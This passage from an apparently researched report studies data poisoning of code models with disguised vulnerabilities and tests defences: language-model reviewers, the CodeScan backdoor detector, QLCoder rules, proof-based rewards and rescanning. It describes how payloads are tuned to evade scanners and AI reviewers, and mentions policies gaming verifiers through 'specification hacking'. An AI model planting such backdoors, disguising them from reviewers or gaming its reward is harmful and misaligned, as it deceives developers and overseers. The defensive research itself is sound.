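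An experiment could separate these effects by planting the same flaw in two copies of a model, plain in one and disguised in the other, then training each copy in two separate runs, one with the trigger in some prompts and one with it in none. Replacing the scanner with a grader that attacks the running program would show whether the disguise still matters when the grader grades what the code does.

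## Defenses tested against disguised vulnerabilities

CodeBreaker's disguises passed nearly all the scanners of 2024, so defenders have looked for other ways to catch them. Researchers have tested language-model reviewers on these disguises, but they have tested automatic rule writing and rewards for machine-checked proofs only on ordinary code. Keeping one scanner secret and rescanning stored data are supported mostly by argument so far, with some indirect evidence from experiments for both.

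### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge code without a rule for each flaw, so in 2024 Yan and colleagues gave CodeBreaker a second stage, in which GPT-4 rewrote a payload repeatedly until a GPT-4 reviewer stopped reporting the flaw. Evading GPT-4 took larger changes than evading scanners. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged syntax tree, payloads for the web-page flaw averaged 0.84 after the first stage and scored 0.75 after the second. For a flaw involving the outdated hash function MD5, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.30.

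The researchers then tested GPT-4 on 30 vulnerabilities disguised in this way. It flagged nothing in 25 of them and only unrelated flaws in 2. In the other 3, it flagged `eval` or a common way of encoding text. To check whether these features alone could trigger warnings, the researchers gave GPT-4 harmless snippets that used them. It flagged all 20 snippets with `eval` and 13 of 20 with the encoding. A developer who relied on such warnings would catch a few disguised vulnerabilities but reject a lot of harmless code.

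The disguises also worked on models that the attacker had not used. Of the 30 payloads, 29 got past Llama 3 and 25 got past Gemini Advanced.

Newer models are much better at catching disguised vulnerabilities. In their 2026 paper on detecting poisoned models, Yan and colleagues followed CodeBreaker's procedure with GPT-4 to produce 300 disguised samples covering all 15 original vulnerability types. Half of the samples were meant to evade scanners, and the other half to evade GPT-4 as well. Three models reviewed each sample twice, once with an open question that asked for up to three vulnerabilities and once with a specific question that named the flaw and asked whether the code contained it. The table shows the share of samples each model caught.

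| Reviewer | Scanner-evading, open question | Scanner-evading, specific question | GPT-4-evading, open question | GPT-4-evading, specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

Naming the flaw in the question sometimes greatly improved detection. For servers open to all networks, GPT-5.4 caught 3 of 10 scanner-evading samples when asked the open question and all 10 when asked about that specific flaw.

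The main weakness of this test is that every sample was vulnerable, so a model that always answered yes to the specific question would have scored 100%. This matters because the language models that Dai and colleagues tested labeled nearly every program vulnerable. Another weakness is that the samples were tuned against GPT-4 rather than the models that caught them.

Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4, and obtained a payload whose web-page flaw GPT-5 did not report. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning correctly described what the code did, but its final answer was that there was no vulnerability. The prompt had asked only for confirmed vulnerabilities, so a specific question might have produced a different answer. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reported flaws that the researchers counted as the wrong kind, but a developer who discards any code with a reported flaw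 would still have rejected this payload. This is only one example, but it shows that an attacker with a current model can find code that some current reviewers pass.

*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) found that review tools built around language models can miss real flaws in ordinary code, and that a hostile author can mislead the tools.

### Probing a finished model for a hidden payload

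Defenders can review training code only if they have it, and someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither its training data nor the trigger. CodeScan, a detector that Yan and colleagues built in 2026, only needs to query the model. It relies on the fact that a poisoned model, given the first token of the payload, often writes the rest even without the trigger.

1. The defender chooses a type of flaw and collects 20 unfinished programs, each cut off just before the place where the flaw could appear.
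2. CodeScan adds the same candidate token to the end of all 20 programs, and the model continues each one for up to 60 tokens.
3. CodeScan compares the continuations line by line as syntax trees, with placeholders for names, values and arguments. Copies of a payload that differ only in a file name therefore end up in the same group.
4. If one or two groups dominate, CodeScan extracts the code pattern they share. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.
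5. GPT-5 mini judges whether the pattern contains the chosen flaw. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned and stops.

A group dominates in step 4 if it has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next group. If no group meets this test, CodeScan calculates the entropy of the group sizes,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of continuations in group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size, and its maximum for K groups is log₂ K. CodeScan gives up on the token if H is more than 85% of that maximum, and otherwise keeps the two largest groups. For example, if the 20 continuations form groups of 12, 5 and 3, the group of 12 dominates. If they form groups of 7, 7 and 6, H is about 1.58, well above the limit of 1.35, so CodeScan moves on.

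The judge in step 5 is necessary because harmless code also repeats. For instance, a model tends to list the months after the token `month`, whatever program it is completing.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models and recovered the right payload from 81. The researchers had poisoned 36 of the 84 with CodeBreaker, and CodeScan recovered the right payload from at least 35 of those. It also flagged all six larger poisoned models, and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models (7.4%).

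That false alarm rate matters if poisoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models are poisoned. CodeScan would flag all 10, but also about 73 of the 990 clean models, so only about 12% of the flagged models would be poisoned. But CodeScan also shows the suspicious code, so a defender can quickly check a false alarm by hand.

CodeScan took 58 minutes on average to scan a poisoned model for one type of flaw. Fees for GPT-5 mini averaged less than two cents per scan in the cases where Yan and colleagues measured them. A clean model usually takes longer because nothing ends the scan early, and the researchers limited each scan to six hours. CodeScan is therefore much too slow to grade programs during training, but a developer could run it once on a finished model.

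The researchers also tested whether an attacker could avoid detection by using less poison or by planting several versions of the same flaw. With an undisguised payload in one model, they varied the poisoned share of the training data from about 0.2% to 5%. CodeScan recovered the payload at every tested share where the attack worked reliably. In a model with three versions of the flaw, CodeScan found two and missed one that was designed to evade GPT-4. Finding any version is enough to reject the model, so the miss matters mainly if a developer tries to repair the model by removing the versions CodeScan found.

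GPT-5 mini could no longer serve as the judge for the payload tuned against GPT-5, so the researchers gave CodeScan the payload's true first token and confirmed by hand that it recovered the right code. This shows that the pattern search still worked, but it doesn't show that a fully automatic scan would have caught the model.

CodeScan also works only when the flaw appears as recurring code. It would probably miss a poisoned model that leaves out permission checks, since an omission has no first token to search for.

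### Writing a scanner rule from a known vulnerability

Once someone has found a disguised vulnerability, a new rule can catch other copies of it. Writing rules for a tool like CodeQL takes expertise, but *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) automated the work with Claude Sonnet 4.

QLCoder starts from a public description of a vulnerability and the vulnerable and fixed versions of the software. The model writes a CodeQL query, and a validator runs it on both versions. The query succeeds if it reports a path through the code that the fix changed in the vulnerable version and no such path in the fixed version. If it fails, the model gets the results and tries again, with up to ten attempts in all.

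In one example, a Java program passed the body of a web request to an XML parser that could fetch outside files. The fix turned that feature off. The query therefore had to identify the request as a source and the parser as a sink, follow the data between them, and report nothing when the feature was off.

QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, or 53.4%. A separate comparison used 130 of these and counted only whether a query found the flaw in the vulnerable version. QLCoder's queries found 80%, while CodeQL's standard rules found 20%. But QLCoder wrote each query for the vulnerability it was tested on, with the fix available. The 80% therefore doesn't estimate how many unknown flaws the queries would find.

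To use QLCoder against a disguised vulnerability, a defender likewise needs an example that someone has already found and a secure version to compare it with. The defender could then run the resulting query on everything else from the same source. This could work well against CodeBreaker, which repeats one disguise many times, but it would help less against an attacker who uses many unrelated disguises. Nobody appears to have tested QLCoder in either case. One of its queries led the researchers to two unknown bugs in other projects, which is the best evidence that its queries can find more than the original flaw.

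Each query took about an hour and cost $2.90 on average. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a working query costs about $5.40. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 hid flows from CodeQL for about $0.51 each, but a defender can reuse a query on any number of files. QLCoder's success rate was lower for vulnerabilities reported in 2025 (46%) than for older ones (58%). It may do even worse on new disguises, because they have no public description.

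### Requiring a proof

The defenses so far all try to recognize bad code. A proof-based grader instead rejects any code without a valid proof, so disguising a vulnerability doesn't help the attacker. A proof can also cover every input, whereas Le and colleagues' FALCON covers only the inputs it tries.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using such a grader for security. Each task includes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. The model being trained writes the program and the notes that an automatic verifier needs to prove it correct, and has up to 20 turns to respond to the verifier's error messages. The verifier checks the program against the specification and also checks some general safety properties, such as that the program never reads outside an array.

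Because almost no program passes completely early in training, Ma and colleagues give partial credit. They sort the required facts into categories, calculate the share proved in each, and take a weighted average, Ω. The score for a submission is

s = Ω − a − 3b + 2v

where a is 1 if the program changes the specification, b is 1 if it tells the verifier to assume something it should prove, and v is 1 if the whole proof succeeds honestly. Each is otherwise 0.

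Suppose a task requires guarantees about the program's output with weight 1 and safety checks with weight 0.5. A program that proves half of the output guarantees and all of the safety checks has Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.67.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete, honest proof | 3 |
| Half the output guarantees and all the safety checks | 0.67 |
| Complete proof of a weakened specification | 0 |
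| Complete proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 |

Cheating therefore never scores higher than an honest partial proof. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of textbook algorithms and small libraries, the share of programs that passed verification rose from 66% to 94%. With a pass-or-fail reward, it reached only 71%. On SWE-Proof, whose tasks come from real problems in Python projects, the share rose from 56% to 100%. These programs reproduce only a simplified version of the relevant project behavior, though. When the policy also had to repair the actual project, the share of problems it solved rose from 60% to 73%.

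These specifications came with the tasks, and training can go wrong if the model writes its own. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true, and the researchers had to add a reward for stronger ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem, "specification hacking", in which a policy earns full reward because the specification requires too little. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) points out that even a perfect verifier guarantees only that a program meets its specification.

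How much work a proof takes therefore depends heavily on which property the developer wants to prove. Reading outside an array or dividing by zero is an error in any program, so a tool can check for it without a separate specification. But these tools still handle ordinary code poorly. *Decalage* (2026) ran one of them, ESBMC, on 293 C++ functions written by language models. ESBMC verified 30%, reported a violation in 42%, and couldn't process 26%. It located 78% of the violations inside its own simplified versions of C++ libraries, so it's unclear how many were real faults in the generated code. A grader that required a clean result would have rejected 70% of the functions, probably including many safe ones.

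Code "verified" by a bounded check can still contain errors, because the check covers only executions up to a chosen number of steps (*Agentic Model Checking*, 2026). If the limit is ten passes through a loop, the check can miss an error on the eleventh. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the tool, ESBMC can sometimes use a form of mathematical induction to prove a property for executions of any length.

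Memory checks would also miss the three flaws in CodeBreaker's poisoning experiments. For example, a program can skip checking a server's identity without causing a memory error. A developer could write the requirement to check identity once for each networking library and reuse it across many tasks, but the rule about who may read a record differs between applications. The typical specification was 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof, which gives some idea of how much work writing one takes.

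No published training run appears to reward proofs of security properties like these in ordinary programs. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find security proofs, but for the design of communication protocols, not the code that implements them.

Someone still has to decide what a secure program must guarantee, but writing the proofs may become the easier part. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, with human guidance, developed a substantial proof about a compiler.

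### Keeping one scanner secret

Nobody seems to have tested a defender who keeps a scanner secret from an attacker trying to evade it. In the closest tests, researchers took disguises that attackers had tuned against some tools and tried them on others. The last two rows of the table use the open question from the 2026 test.

| Tools used to tune the disguise | Tool not used in tuning | Disguises that passed |
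|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code | CodeQL | 94% |
| GPT-4 | Llama 3 | 97% |
| GPT-4 | Gemini Advanced | 83% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | 11% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5 mini | 5% |

The rows use different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Hiding the scanner from the attacker would, by itself, have helped only slightly in 2024, because most disguised vulnerabilities also evaded other tools from that period that the attacker had not tried. The large improvement came from newer, more capable reviewers. A defender who can run only one hidden check should therefore choose the most capable one, preferably one that works differently from the public scanners.

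A secret check also becomes much less useful if the attacker learns its results. For instance, if a data hub openly accepts or rejects each contribution, an attacker can keep disguising the code in new ways and resubmitting it until it passes. The hub could delay its decisions to make this harder, but that too is untested.

### Rescanning stored data

Rescanning could catch poison that earlier scans missed, because planted files stay fixed while the defender's tools improve. The 2026 test of disguised samples supports this, because GPT-5 mini caught about 95% of disguises tuned against GPT-4. But the samples were newly made, and no published experiment appears to have rescanned a real training set to look for old poison.

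All 70 of Cao and colleagues' rewrites that evaded CodeQL also evaded a newer release of it. A developer who only updates the scanner may therefore find nothing new, while a newer language model might find most of the disguised vulnerabilities.

False alarms are easier to tolerate when filtering training data than when computing a reward. Suppose a developer screens CodeBreaker's 80,000 training files, 140 of which contain the payload, with a model that catches 95% of payloads and wrongly flags 5% of the other files. The model would flag about 133 poisoned files and 3,990 harmless ones. Only about 3% of the flagged files would be poisoned, but the developer could discard all of them and still keep about 95% of the data. In practice, the share of poisoned files caught would be less predictable, because the model would probably catch either nearly all copies of a given disguise or almost none.

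Newer models are better at reviewing code, but that skill does not automatically make the code they write secure. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can find vulnerabilities in code that they or other models wrote. In the study by Blain and Noiseux, however, telling models to follow good security practice reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 65% to 61%. A separate review step is therefore likely to help more than a security instruction in the prompt.

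Attackers can use the same models as defenders, as the payload tuned against GPT-5 shows, but they can't use models that don't exist yet. Much better reviewers were available within two years of the disguises made with GPT-4 in 2024, but a model trained on the poisoned files could have been in use that whole time.
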